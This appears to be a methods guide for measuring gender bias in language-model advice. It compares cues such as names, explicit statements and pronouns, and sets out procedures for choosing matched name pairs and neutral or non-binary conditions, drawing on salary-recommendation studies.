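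The researchers then asked whether the advice followed the cue or the inference. They used a regression to estimate how the answer related to each of three factors while holding the other two constant: the race that the cue signalled, the race that the model inferred and the reading difficulty of the prompt. Inferred race was significant in seven of the nine combinations, and in those it had a larger effect than the cue. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended a salary $1,239 higher when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White, but only $238 higher when the cue signalled that the user was Black. When the analysis included five more measures of wording, inferred race was significant in only four combinations, though it still had a larger effect than the cue in all four.

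A cue can also change an answer without any such inference. OLMo never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger disparities in its advice than in the other two models' advice. A model's guess about a user when asked may also differ from whatever it relies on when giving advice.

Even so, the check helps to interpret a small gap. Suppose, in an invented case, that an explicit statement lowers the recommended salary for women by $5,000 relative to men. From names, the model infers the right gender 60 percent of the time and otherwise answers "unknown". If names affect the advice only through that inference, the expected gap is

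0.6 × $5,000 = $3,000.

A measured gap near $3,000 would then be consistent with the model responding to gender in the same way for both cues, but less often when the cue is a name. A gap of zero, or one that favours women, would suggest that one of the cues conveys something besides gender.

### Six cues and the salary question

Weeber and colleagues compared six cues. Four gave a name or an explicit statement, in either the system prompt or the user's message, and two were conversation histories, one kind written by people and the other by language models. They put 1,666 questions to seven models, GPT-4o mini and six from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and collected about 10.5 million answers. The questions covered eight tasks, including salary, medical and legal advice, checking health claims and judging the Reddit disputes.

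Each cue was tested on eight tasks for three attributes (gender, ethnicity and age), which made 24 comparisons between personas. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in one of them, human conversation histories in nine, and explicit statements in the user's message in 20. A researcher who tested only one cue could therefore have concluded either that these models treat almost everyone alike or that they treat personas differently in most comparisons, depending on the cue.

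Many of the gender differences involved non-binary personas. The next table covers only women and men, and the contrast between cues is smaller.

| Cue | Recommended salary, women minus men | Tasks with a significant difference between women and men (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, system prompt | −$56 | 0 |
| Name, user's message | −$243 | 0 |
| Explicit statement, system prompt | −$772 | 1 |
| Explicit statement, user's message | −$835 | 3 |
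| Conversation history, human | −$43 | 0 |
| Conversation history, model-written | −$29 | 1 |

None of the salary gaps was statistically significant, but the test was not very sensitive. It pooled the answers for all jobs instead of comparing the woman's and the man's answer for each job, so differences in pay between jobs can hide a gap of several hundred dollars.

On questions about government benefits, two cues gave significant results in opposite directions. When users stated their gender, the models told women they qualified 2.4 percentage points more often than they told men. With model-written histories, the models told women they qualified 1.2 points less often than they told men.

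### Why cues can correlate and still disagree

In the same experiment, the six cues correlated with one another at between 0.91 and 0.96, and at above 0.98 on the salary questions. These figures are consistent with the table because a correlation and a gender gap measure different things. The salary correlations are high because jobs that pay well get high recommendations under every cue. The gender gap is small compared with that variation between jobs, so it has little effect on the correlations.

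An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be.

| Job level | Woman, by name | Man, by name | Woman, by statement | Man, by statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | $101,000 | $100,000 | $98,000 | $100,000 |
| Middle | $121,000 | $120,000 | $118,000 | $120,000 |
| Senior | $151,000 | $150,000 | $148,000 | $150,000 |

At every level, the woman's figure is exactly $3,000 lower with the statement than with the name, so her answers under the two cues have a correlation of 1. The men's answers are identical, so theirs is also 1. Yet the average difference, D, is +$1,000 with the name and −$2,000 with the statement. In symbols, for any constant k,

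corr(X + k, Y) = corr(X, Y),

because a correlation depends only on how answers vary around their own average. Adding k to every woman's answer changes D by k and leaves the correlation as it was.

Tonneau and colleagues subtract the no-cue answer, which removes the variation between jobs, but a correlation is still unaffected by a shift that is the same for every job. Their results also suggest that much of a cue's effect is unrelated to the group it signals. The shifts for Black and White users under the same cue correlated at about 0.98, compared with about 0.66 for the same group under different cues.

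### System prompt or user's message

The evidence on placement is conflicting. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, then asked for a description of each group. For each group described, they measured the gap in negative sentiment between the user identity that got the harshest description and the one that got the mildest. For five of the six models, this gap was wider when the user's identity was in the system prompt, by as much as 0.335 on the sentiment score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Placement made almost no difference for GPT-4o mini.

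Weeber and colleagues found the reverse. In their pairwise tests, an explicit statement in the system prompt produced significant differences in only 10 of the 24 comparisons, about half as many as one in the user's message. They attribute this to the user's message coming later, right next to the question.

Differences in wording may account for much of the conflict. In Neumann and colleagues' experiment, the user's message said only "I am" followed by the group, while the system prompt named the group and also asked for a tailored answer, "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". Weeber and colleagues used nearly the same wording in the system prompt and the user's message. The tasks also differed, and the only model in both experiments was GPT-4o mini, for which Neumann and colleagues found no placement effect that the other study could contradict.

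*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* compared two other positions, ChatGPT's memory and its custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. When names signaled gender, the rates of harmful gender stereotypes in the two positions correlated at 0.97. This is some evidence that the choice between them matters little for names, although the overall rate could still be higher in one position than in the other.

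A researcher studying the effect of placement should put the same sentence, such as "The user's gender is female", in each position. For other purposes, the best position is where the information would appear in the deployed system.

### When the model plays the persona

When the model plays a character, the prompt needs an instruction to take on the role as well as a gender cue. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) combined three cues with three role formats in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. The cues were a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a description ("a Hispanic woman") and labelled categories ("a person of race Hispanic, and gender female"). The formats were "You are…", "Think of…" and an interview in which the character has already stated a gender and ethnicity. Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios as members of 15 groups, and answered survey questions as members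 of eight.

Lutz and colleagues measured stereotyping by counting the words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for a reference group (men, in the case of gender). Names and the interview format produced the fewest such words in all five models. The words that marked White women's self-descriptions included "blonde", "yoga" and "slender".

However, names did not make the survey answers more accurate. Lutz and colleagues measured the distance between each model's answers and those of real Americans in the same group, where lower is better. The best-performing model averaged 0.14 with names in every format, and 0.12 with descriptions or labelled categories in the interview format. Names may reduce stereotypes partly because they are a weaker signal of the group, in which case the answers would also reflect less of the group's real opinions. The study put all of these personas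 in the user's message, so the results may not apply to a character defined in a system prompt.

### A procedure for the salary question

1. **Use at least two cues of different kinds.** One should be a cue that the deployed chatbot would often meet, such as a name in a memory line. An explicit statement is a good second choice because it isolates gender best. Two lists of names are too similar to count as two cues.

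2. **Change the cue and its position separately.** If the name is in a memory line and the statement is in the user's message, a difference between their results could come from either. Putting both in the memory line first avoids this.

3. **Ask the model what gender it infers.** In a separate conversation, show it the same prompt and offer three answers: woman, man or unknown. Include the prompt without a cue, because the model may assume that a software engineer is a man. Keeping this question out of the salary conversation prevents it from drawing attention to gender there. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) investigated a similar risk, by asking models to report whether gender had influenced their decisions, and found that the request did not explain the changed decisions of Qwen3-Max. It also found that such reports did not make the influence of gender transparent,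 so they can't replace a comparison of the answers.

4. **Report each cue separately.** In Weeber and colleagues' data, the salary gap for cues in the user's message was −$835 with an explicit statement and −$243 with a name. Their average, −$539, describes neither. Tonneau and colleagues recommend giving the result for each cue together with the range, which for all six cues in that experiment runs from −$835 to −$29.

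## Choosing names that differ in gender and little else

Two first names rarely differ in gender alone. In *Sex Bias in the Naming of Stimulus Persons* (1993), Joseph Kasof examined the names used in 230 published studies of sexism and fear of success. He found that the men's and women's names also differed in attractiveness and in the age and intellectual competence they suggested, and that each difference tended to favour the men. The researchers who ran the studies had generally assumed that a pair such as John and Joan conveyed only sex, but a reader with no prejudice against women could have rated John above Joan because of these other differences.

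Kasof then compared the names with the results in a sample of the sexism studies. The more a study's names favoured men, the more its results did too, but only where readers learned little else about the person. The salary question is such a case, because it gives the model only a name, an occupation and five years' experience.

Many persona experiments still choose names by popularity. The hiring study *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) took the 25 most common names for each gender from the US Census Bureau, so that the model would recognize them. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), which measures gender bias in AI-assisted student essays, used the 100 most frequent names for each gender. Its men's list includes Walter, Harold and Albert, Liam, Mason and Noah, and Jose and Juan. Popular names signal gender clearly, but choosing names this way doesn't ensure that the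 women's names match the men's in the age or ethnicity they suggest.

### What a name suggests to people

A man's name and a woman's name can suggest different ages as well as different genders. In *What Age Is in a Name?*, Johfre (2020) asked 830 online workers in the United States to imagine an average person with a given first name and guess that person's age. Across 228 names, the average guess ranged from 16 for Cayden to 66 for Deloris. It was 31.5 for Emily and 41.4 for Michael, so an experiment with those two names compares a woman with a man who sounds about ten years older. Goldberg's John and Joan differ by only one letter, but the average guess was 43 for John and 56 for Joan. The Black names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study also sounded significantly younger than the White ones.

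Birth records are only a rough guide to how old a name sounds. Johfre found that names with a long period of popularity, such as Anna and Catherine, sound younger than the people who have them. Emma was common in two generations. It ranks ninth among women in the Social Security Administration's *Top names of the 1890s*, and the agency's *Top names of the 1990s* lists 58,252 girls with the name. Respondents guessed an average age of 28.5 for Emma, but their guesses had a standard deviation of 14 years, compared with 9 for Kristen, which sounds equally young.

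**Class and ethnicity.** Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 ratings of 1,000 full names. Respondents expected people with White and Asian names to have more education and income than people with Black names, and expected the least of both from people with Hispanic names. Even when told the person's degree, respondents placed Black names in a lower class than White names with the same degree, though the gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

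Both names in a gender pair should therefore suggest the same ethnicity. They may still suggest different classes, because individual names can differ from the average for their group. Mary and Richard, for example, both differed significantly from the average White name in perceived education and income. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) reports ratings of 336 first names on 26 characteristics, which varied widely even among names of the same race and gender.

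It is less clear how much of this variation concerns class. Johfre asked raters whether the person's parents had probably attended college, and found only moderate differences between the highest-rated names (including Hannah, Connor and Elizabeth) and the lowest. These differences were mostly associated with perceived race. But she did not choose the names to vary in class, and parents' education is only one measure of class.

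**Migration background.** In *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, Landgrave and Weller (2021) had people rate the names from their correspondence audit, along with some others. Changing Joe to Jose, with the surname Garcia or Martinez, raised the share who thought the man was a non-citizen by 19 percentage points. The share was also lower for Martinez than for Garcia.

In the audit, conducted shortly before the ratings, the researchers emailed 4,460 state legislators, each time as one of twelve fictitious men who wanted help registering to vote. Legislators replied less often to names that sounded lower-class, both across and within ethnic groups. Perceived class could vary widely within a group. For example, 45 percent of raters thought Jamal Gaines was working class, but only 20 percent thought Tyreke Brown was. With only twelve names, some trait other than class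 could explain the pattern, but gender could not, because all twelve were men's names. A researcher who compares one woman's name with one man's name could mistake an effect of class or another such trait for a gender gap.

### Which differences to remove

Kasof offered a list of men's and women's names matched on several variables. The list is now more than thirty years old, so its names suggest older people than they did when he compiled it. Matching names on perceived competence also raises a problem that matching them on age does not.

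*Perceived Biological and Social Characteristics*, a set of ratings for 2,000 German first names, found that most of the names rated highest for intelligence and competence were men's, while all those rated highest for warmth and attractiveness were women's. If a name sounds less competent because it is a woman's, that difference is part of the effect of believed gender. A researcher who matches names on perceived competence has to pick women's names that sound unusually competent or men's names that sound unusually incompetent, which removes some of the bias the experiment is meant to measure.

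It makes sense to match names on the age, class and ethnicity they suggest, and to let competence and warmth differ. Women as a group are not ten years younger than men, so if the women in an experiment sound ten years younger, the gap comes from the choice of names. A particular name can still sound incompetent for reasons unrelated to gender, and choosing names close to the average for their gender avoids this.

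Crabtree and colleagues describe a similar choice for race. Some researchers would keep names that signal both race and class, because they regard the link between the two as part of how discrimination works. Others would look for names that separate them. Crabtree and colleagues think either can be right, depending on what the study is meant to estimate.

### What a name suggests to a model

The ratings so far come from people. A model may interpret names differently, though there is some sign that it interprets age and ethnicity similarly. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model inferred race from voters' names. The voters it labelled Black were 7.4 years younger than expected from their self-reported race, almost entirely because of the voters for whom it returned "Unknown". Johfre's respondents showed a similar pattern, with only Leroy, of the 228 names, sounding both clearly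 Black and over 40.

A model learns about a name from the text it appears in, so it learns less about rare names. *It's All in the Name* (2019), which swapped names in training text to reduce gender bias, therefore paired names by frequency. It also matched them by how gender-specific they were, because frequency alone could have paired a name used for both genders, such as Taylor, with a strongly gendered one. From the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender, it chose the set of pairs with the smallest total difference in frequency and gender specificity.

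A model reads text in pieces called *tokens*. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer one is several. An and Rudinger (2023) found in *Nichelle and Nancy* that both the number of tokens in a first name and its demographic associations affected how earlier language models treated it.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, found that this splitting is related to gender. Among 7,469 fairly common names from Florida voter records, 49.8 percent of men's names were a single token for at least one of twelve tokenizers, compared with 25.7 percent of women's. The share ranged from 12.1 percent for Black women's names to 64.8 percent for White men's. After adjustment for frequency, length and ethnicity, the odds of being a single token were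 still 3.36 times higher for men's names.

Whether this affects a model's answers is less certain. Nayeem and Rafiei matched 200 single-token names with 200 names of the same gender and ethnicity that split into two or three tokens. They read the internal state of three models partway through processing an application. For a fellowship applicant, two of the models leaned more towards words such as "excellent" when the name was a single token, and the third showed almost no difference. By the last layer, which produces the answer, the fellowship difference had shrunk and a similar difference for hiring had reversed. How often each name occurred in the training text may explain both the splitting and the models' response, but Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe this.

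*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) found no visible effect of token count on which names models chose. The study gave five small models 300,000 sentences with a blank and asked which of two first names fitted better. Apart from the order of the options, gender affected the choice most, followed by age, popularity and race. The names that models chose most often had about as many tokens as the rest. However, the study compared averages without matching, and picking a name for a sentence is a different task from giving advice. Counting tokens takes little effort, so it is still worth matching names on token count.

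Names that evoke famous people also complicate the comparison. Michael with the surname Jordan suggests the basketball player, and Taylor with the surname Swift suggests the singer. A first name alone can evoke a fictional character. Emma is the heroine of a Jane Austen novel, so the name probably appears in text more often than the birth figures suggest.

### Associations that do not reach the answer

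A model may associate a name with high status without treating that person better. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which belong to a recognizable elite. Eight models first divided 100 probability points among levels of status, such as the prestige of the university a person with that surname had attended. They then scored fictitious applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, in which only the name changed.

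Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames a probability of high status 62 points higher than common ones, and seven of the eight models showed a significant difference. Elite surnames are also rarer, so the models might have been reacting to unusual names in general. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because all eight models also rated elite surnames above a third group that was rare but not elite.

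Scores hardly differed between elite and common surnames, and Gemini's differed by only a hundredth of a point. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, put the effect within 0.10 standard deviations for five of the eight models. The estimates for two others were too imprecise to tell, and Llama 4 Maverick showed a small advantage for elite names, close to the margin. Models with stronger associations did not show a significantly larger advantage for elite names (r = 0.20, p = 0.63), but eight models are too few to estimate that correlation well.

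Qwen 3.7 Max gave applications lower scores when they included a name, by about 3 points for elite and common surnames and 6 for rare ones. A researcher who compared only named with nameless applications might have mistaken the drop for an effect of status.

The result does not carry over directly to the salary question. The study varied surnames and class, and each application contained four pieces of relevant evidence, whereas the salary prompt offers very little. Kasof's finding suggests that names matter more when there is little evidence. Abdullah X had also planned to repeat the runs and try the prompts in English, but did neither because spending passed a limit set beforehand.

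An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, found that a more feminine internal representation of a first name often made a model more likely to predict a female-dominated job. But they could not reliably use these representations to detect biased output.

A mismatch in how names sound makes a result suspect but doesn't prove it wrong. A *placebo pair*, two prompts that differ in a detail other than gender, can check this directly. Allison and Katherine are both women's names and were similarly common in the 1990s, but Johfre's respondents put their ages at 30 and 42. If the model recommends the same salary to both, how old the names sound is unlikely to explain a gap between women and men in that prompt.

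### Matching names step by step

The steps below produce names for the software engineer. Someone with five years' experience is likely to be around thirty, so the names should suit people born in the 1990s.

1. Draw candidates from birth or voter records. The Social Security Administration publishes yearly counts, by sex, for every name given to at least five babies. Voter files such as Florida's also record race and ethnicity.

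2. Set a threshold for gender share, meaning the births of the intended gender divided by all births with that name. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) treated any name below 95 percent as neutral, while Nayeem and Rafiei accepted 65 or 70 percent in different analyses. The choice matters for names like Alexis, which went to 131,199 girls and 16,262 boys in the 1990s, a share of 89 percent. The stricter threshold is better here, because a model that is unsure of the gender may show a smaller gap.

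3. Match on birth decade, then check how old the names sound. Ratings such as Johfre's will catch a name like Emma that was also popular in another era.

4. Match on ethnicity and class. Crabtree and colleagues required at least 90 percent of a first name's bearers to be White for it to count as a White name. For class, Elder and Hayes's database covers American names. Ghekiere and colleagues (2025) provide ratings of 1,078 names in nine European countries, including gender and socioeconomic status.

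5. Match on frequency and token count. Count the tokens in the name as it appears in the prompt, including the space before it, because the same letters can split differently elsewhere. If the model's tokenizer is not public, short and common names are the safest choice. Nayeem and Rafiei found 4,052 names that were a single token for all twelve tokenizers.

6. Give both people in a pair the same surname, and use different surnames for different pairs. In Landgrave and Weller's ratings, 13 percent of people took Michael Gonzalez for a non-citizen and 1.5 percent took John Chavez for one. Then ask the model, in a separate conversation, who each full name refers to, and drop any that it identifies as a celebrity.

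7. Repeat until there are many names per gender, preferably twenty or more. A single name may have associations that no rating covers, and several names also let the analysis estimate how much answers vary from one name to the next.

When several candidates pass, a score can choose among them. Nayeem and Rafiei used one to pair names of the same gender, and it adapts easily to pairs of a woman's name *w* and a man's name *m*:

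score = |ln(count_w / count_m)| + 0.25 × |length_w − length_m| + 1.5 × |ethnic share_w − ethnic share_m| + 1.5 × |gender share_w − gender share_m| + 0.25 if the first letters differ.

Each gender share is for the name's own gender, and a lower score means a closer match. Leaving out the two shares, Erika and Erik score 0.04 for frequency plus 0.25 for one extra letter, or 0.29. Michaela and Michael score 2.99 + 0.25 = 3.24. The weights are a judgement. A doubling in frequency counts as much as a 46-point difference in ethnic share, which would give ethnicity far too little weight if the names did not already come from the same ethnic group. The score doesn't include perceived age or class, so it can't replace the earlier steps.

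### Eight candidate pairs

The births in this table come from the Social Security Administration and the perceived ages from Johfre.

| Woman's name, man's name | Births in the 1990s (girls, boys) | Perceived age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma, Ethan | 58,252, 66,930 | 28.5, 27.8 | Keep |
| Emily, Michael | 237,262, 462,466 | 31.5, 41.4 | Reject: ten years apart |
| Hannah, Connor | 158,818, 57,391 | 26.2, 28.2 | Doubtful: unequal frequency |
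| Maria, Scott | 70,911, 49,019 | 40.1, 39.6 | Reject: different ethnic associations |
| Taylor, Tyler | 169,040, 262,320 | No ratings | Reject: 26 percent of Taylors were boys |
| Michaela, Michael | 23,173, 462,466 | None for Michaela, 41.4 | Reject: Michael is 20 times as common |
| Dominique, Dominic | 23,649, 25,639 | No ratings | Undecided: gender share unknown |
| Erika, Erik | 35,076, 33,605 | No ratings | Keep if age and class ratings agree |

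Emma and Ethan are the best pair with data on both births and ages. They are close in frequency and perceived age, and both are among the names that Johfre's respondents most strongly associated with young White people. The pair has two small flaws, which are that some people named Emma are older and that the name is familiar from fiction. Class ratings and tokens still need to be checked for both names.

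Matching names more closely on one criterion can make them differ more on another. Hannah and Connor sound about equally old, and both are among the five names that suggested the most educated parents, but Hannah was almost three times as common. Cody, with 146,486 births and a perceived age of 27.4, is much closer to Hannah in frequency but is not among the names with the highest class ratings. A researcher can compare Hannah with both names. If the gap is the same in both comparisons, neither mismatch is likely to matter much.

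Dominique and Dominic may be a worse pair than it looks from the counts, because the table of the top 200 names omits boys called Dominique. The boys' list ends at 15,946 births, so there could have been almost that many, and girls could make up as little as 60 percent of Dominiques. Checking this requires the full birth file. The name also belongs to a well-known male basketball player, Dominique Wilkins.

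### Near-identical names or a large pool

Pairs such as Dominic and Dominique or Erik and Erika share a root and usually an origin, so they differ in fewer other ways. They also make it easy to see what changed between two prompts. But there are not many such pairs, and their remaining differences tend to go in the same direction. English often forms the woman's name by adding letters to the man's. Danielle, Gabrielle, Dominique, Erika and Michaela are all longer than their male counterparts, and all except Erika were less common in the 1990s. Longer and rarer names are more likely to split into several tokens. Adding more pairs would not cancel out these differences, although in a few, such as Julian and Julia, the man's name is longer.

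A large pool of unrelated names averages out differences that don't correlate with gender. If one woman's name sounds wealthy and another sounds poor, the two roughly balance, and no single name decides the result. But a pool doesn't remove differences that do correlate with gender. Suppose the women's names sound five years younger on average, and the model recommends $400 more for each additional year of age. The women will get $2,000 less than the men whether the pool has ten names or a thousand, and the larger pool will only make the wrong answer more precise. Kasof's 230 studies had this problem. They used many different names, but the names still favoured men overall.

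The best main design is a large pool of matched pairs, most of them with unrelated names, plus a few near-identical pairs that the researcher analyses separately. The two sets have different weaknesses. If the woman's recommended salary is about $2,000 lower in both, the ages of the names in the pool and the extra letters in Erika are both unlikely explanations. If the gap appears in only one set, the researcher should check how the names in that set differ before attributing the gap to gender.

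## Using pronouns, titles and gender words, including neutral and non-binary conditions

Pronouns, titles and words such as "woman" need less matching than first names do, but they still convey more than gender, and how much more depends on how the prompt uses them. They also let an experiment include people who are neither women nor men, which is hard to do with names.

### What each cue adds

A prompt can use a pronoun in passing, as in "She has five years' experience", or the user can announce it, as in "My pronouns are she/her". English speakers need some way to refer to an applicant, so a pronoun used in passing reveals little except gender. Announcing pronouns is optional and more common among some people than others, so it could also suggest that the user is young, has liberal politics or works at a company where people list pronouns in their email signatures. The evidence below shows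 that the announcement can change an answer, but not which association is responsible.

Putting the pronoun announcement in both prompts of a pair doesn't guarantee that its associations cancel out. If fewer men than women announce their pronouns, "he/him" might suggest a more unusual applicant than "she/her" does.

A pronoun can become ambiguous when the prompt mentions another person of the same gender. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) used a language model to rewrite first-person sentences in the second and third person. In one example, a cleaner expects payment from a female boss "because I keep her house clean daily". In "he keeps her house clean", the house is still clearly the boss's, but in "she keeps her house clean", it could be the cleaner's own, so the meaning changes along with the gender. A salary prompt that mentions a female manager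 can have the same problem, which leaving the manager out avoids.

"Mrs" conventionally means that a woman is married, but "Mr" doesn't indicate marital status, so comparing Mrs Garcia with Mr Garcia changes both gender and the information about marital status. "Ms" is a better match for "Mr". Whether marital status affects salary advice is a separate question, and Geiger and colleagues list titles among the cues they did not test. "Ms" and "Mrs" would make a simple placebo pair, since both are women's titles.

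There is better evidence that titles are strong gender cues. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) wrote 640 short texts with the help of 100 native English speakers, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite them as journalism or comedy. Both models more often introduced a gender that the pronouns didn't support when the text identified a person by a title or a family term such as "wife" than when it used a name or occupation. For example, in a text that calls a Mrs. Thompson "they" throughout, GPT-4o kept "they" inside a quotation but changed it to "she" everywhere else.

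"Woman" and "female" differ in register. "Woman" is the everyday word for an adult, while "female" also covers girls and animals and is common on forms and in medical records. As a noun, as in "I am a female", it can sound clinical or disparaging. It is plausible, but not established, that the choice of word affects salary advice. The safest choice is to pair "woman" with "man" and "female" with "male", and to compare "woman" with "female" as another placebo pair.

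### Pronouns in 98,800 salary prompts

Geiger and colleagues used both kinds of pronoun cue. In the graduate's prompt, the user gave their pronouns as "he/him", "she/her" or "they/them", or gave none. In the hiring manager's prompt, a sentence about the graduate's degree began with "He", "She", "They" or "The candidate". The researchers combined these four conditions with 50 university conditions, 19 majors and the two speakers to make 7,600 prompts. They sent each prompt 13 times to each of four ChatGPT versions, for a total of 98,800 prompts per version.

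The table shows how much the average recommendation to the graduate rose when the prompt included a pronoun announcement.

| ChatGPT version | "he/him" | "she/her" | "they/them" | Woman minus man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | +$3,203 | +$2,356 | +$2,079 | −$847 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | +$3,118 | +$2,335 | +$3,936 | −$783 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +$1,650 | +$326 | +$2,811 | −$1,324 |
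| GPT-4o | +$1,452 | +$644 | +$1,339 | −$809 |

All twelve announcements raised the average, although the increases for "she/her" on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did not meet the researchers' strict significance threshold. In every version, the mean of the three increases was larger than the gap between "he/him" and "she/her", so announcing a pronoun mattered more, on average, than which of those two it was.

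An assumed gender can't explain this pattern by itself. If ChatGPT had only guessed the graduate's gender when the announcement was missing, the average recommendation should have fallen between the man's and the woman's, but it was lower than both. The announcement must have had some other effect. Youth and workplace culture are weaker explanations here than elsewhere, because every prompt already described a recent graduate joining Google in the San Francisco Bay Area. Perhaps any extra personal detail would have raised the average recommendation, which a control sentence such as "My interview was on a Tuesday" could test.

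In the manager's prompt, which used the pronoun in passing, the gap between "he" and "she" was not significant for any version. This fits the idea that such pronouns have less effect, though the change of speaker may also have contributed.

### University and major as a yardstick

The gender gap was small compared with the ranges across majors and universities. For each of four ChatGPT versions, Geiger and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much naming a given major or university changed the recommendation, compared with naming none. On average across the versions, naming computer science raised the recommendation by $5,991 and naming history lowered it by $12,558, a range of $18,549. Naming Harvard raised it by $7,100 and naming the University of Phoenix's online programme lowered it by $4,465, a range of $11,565. The gap between "he/him" and "she/her" in the graduate's prompt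 averaged $941, about a twentieth of the range for majors and a twelfth of the range for universities.

These ratios make gender look less important than it is because they compare one pair of pronouns with the extremes of two long lists. A more typical comparison is with the University of California, Berkeley, which added $1,858, about twice the gender gap. This comparison is still approximate because the regressions combined the graduate's prompts with the manager's.

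Comparing the effect of pronouns with the effects of major and university shows only how large it is. An employer might have a reason to pay a program manager with a computer science degree more than one with a history degree, but a $941 difference for stating a different pronoun needs a different justification. Geiger and colleagues treat gender as a protected attribute that should not change the recommendation at all, and they leave open how much major and university may properly count.

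### Six profiles and Alex Wilson

Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, tested whether a person's gender affects how likable and easy to get along with models judge them to be. They wrote six descriptions of employees at an AI startup, two each with attractive, mixed and unattractive personalities. They swapped the gender in each by changing the name and pronouns, so that Dominic Reyes became Dominique Reyes. Fourteen models rated both versions three times on a scale from 1 to 7. The original profiles averaged 4.22 and the swapped ones 4.21, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.876).

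This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the original set was balanced between men and women, and swapping everyone's gender kept it balanced. Suppose the models rated every woman 0.4 points lower than an otherwise identical man. Both sets would lose 0.2 points on average, so the difference between them would be zero. Detecting a uniform gender gap of any size requires subtracting the man's rating from the woman's in every pair, as *Plausible but Not Valid* did with its sign correction.

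The results for the six profiles rule out an effect large enough to outweigh the described personalities. After the swap, only two adjacent profiles changed places in the ranking, and the attractive profiles still scored about four points higher than the unattractive ones.

A second test avoids the balancing problem. Mahmud and colleagues took one mixed profile, named the person Alex Wilson and changed only the pronouns. Alex averaged 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they", and the differences were not significant (p = 0.238). The published averages and test statistic imply an error variance of about 0.029, so the standard error of the difference between "she" and "he" is roughly

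√(2 × 0.029 / 14) ≈ 0.064.

The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about −0.24 to +0.02. The data are compatible with no gap, but also with a penalty of almost a quarter of a point for "she". The result is also an average over fourteen models, some of which may have favoured Alex as a woman and others as a man.

Even a corrected analysis of the six pairs would leave a lot of uncertainty about other profiles. If the gender gap varied across profiles with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average over six would have a margin of error of 2.57 × 0.3 / √6, or about 0.3 points. Reducing this margin would require more profiles, not more runs of the same profiles or more models.

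The profiles also described each person's character at length. Kasof found that names mattered mainly when readers knew little else, so a model might ignore gender here and still respond to it in a short salary question. Mahmud and colleagues warn against concluding that models, or the 198 people who rated the same profiles, are generally free of gender bias.

### Four different third conditions

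Researchers often want a condition besides "woman" and "man", either as a baseline or to include non-binary people. The following four conditions are easy to confuse.

| Condition | Wording in the salary example | What it conveys | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | "I am applying for a software engineering job." | Nothing explicit about gender | The advice to users who don't mention gender |
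| Unisex name | "My name is Taylor, and I am applying for a software engineering job." | Probably a woman or a man, but unclear which | The effect of uncertainty about gender |
| "They" | "I am hiring an engineer. They have five years' experience." | A person of unstated gender, or a non-binary person | The effect of neutral wording |
| "Non-binary" | "I am non-binary, and I am applying for a software engineering job." | A stated gender identity | The treatment of non-binary users |

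A prompt with no cue is not a neutral baseline if the model fills in a gender. Kotek and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini did so along stereotyped lines, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor, and leaned towards "he" when the noun was ambiguous. They also assigned genders to the writers of the texts. One first-person account of a visit to a barber, with no stated gender, was retold as a story about a client and "his hair". Models can also lean towards women. Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eight models in German to describe a person, with no gender or stereotype in the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku made 93 percent of the people women, while Mistral Nemo made 72 percent of them men. Inventing a character differs from guessing who is asking for advice, but the results show how far a default can be from an even split.

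If a model responds only to its guess, and p is the probability that it gives to the user being a woman, its average answer without a cue is roughly

Y(none) = p × Y(F) + (1 − p) × Y(M).

Suppose p is 0.2 for a software engineer, and the model recommends $115,000 to women and $120,000 to men. The answer without a cue is $119,000. Against that baseline, women appear to lose $4,000 and men to gain $1,000, which looks more like a penalty for women than a bonus for men. If p were 0.8, as it might be for a nurse, the same $5,000 gap would look like a bonus for men. We therefore can't tell from the baseline which group the model treats abnormally. It is still useful for describing the advice that most users get.

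A *unisex name* leaves a person's gender open but doesn't suggest that they are neither female nor male, since most people called Taylor or Alex are women or men. If a model gives such a user an answer halfway between the woman's and the man's, it may be unsure which the user is, so the answer is no evidence of how it would treat someone who is non-binary. Unisex names work better as a background for another cue, as in the Alex Wilson test. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave five models a sentence with a name and a pronoun and asked for the person's likely gender identity. When the name was unisex and the pronoun was "he" or "she", the models followed the pronoun between 78.5 and 100 percent of the time. Gendered names interfered much more. When a woman's name appeared with "he", Claude 4 Sonnet chose "male" in only 41.7 percent of cases. The question included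 an instruction to rely on the pronouns, so models may follow them even less in ordinary use.

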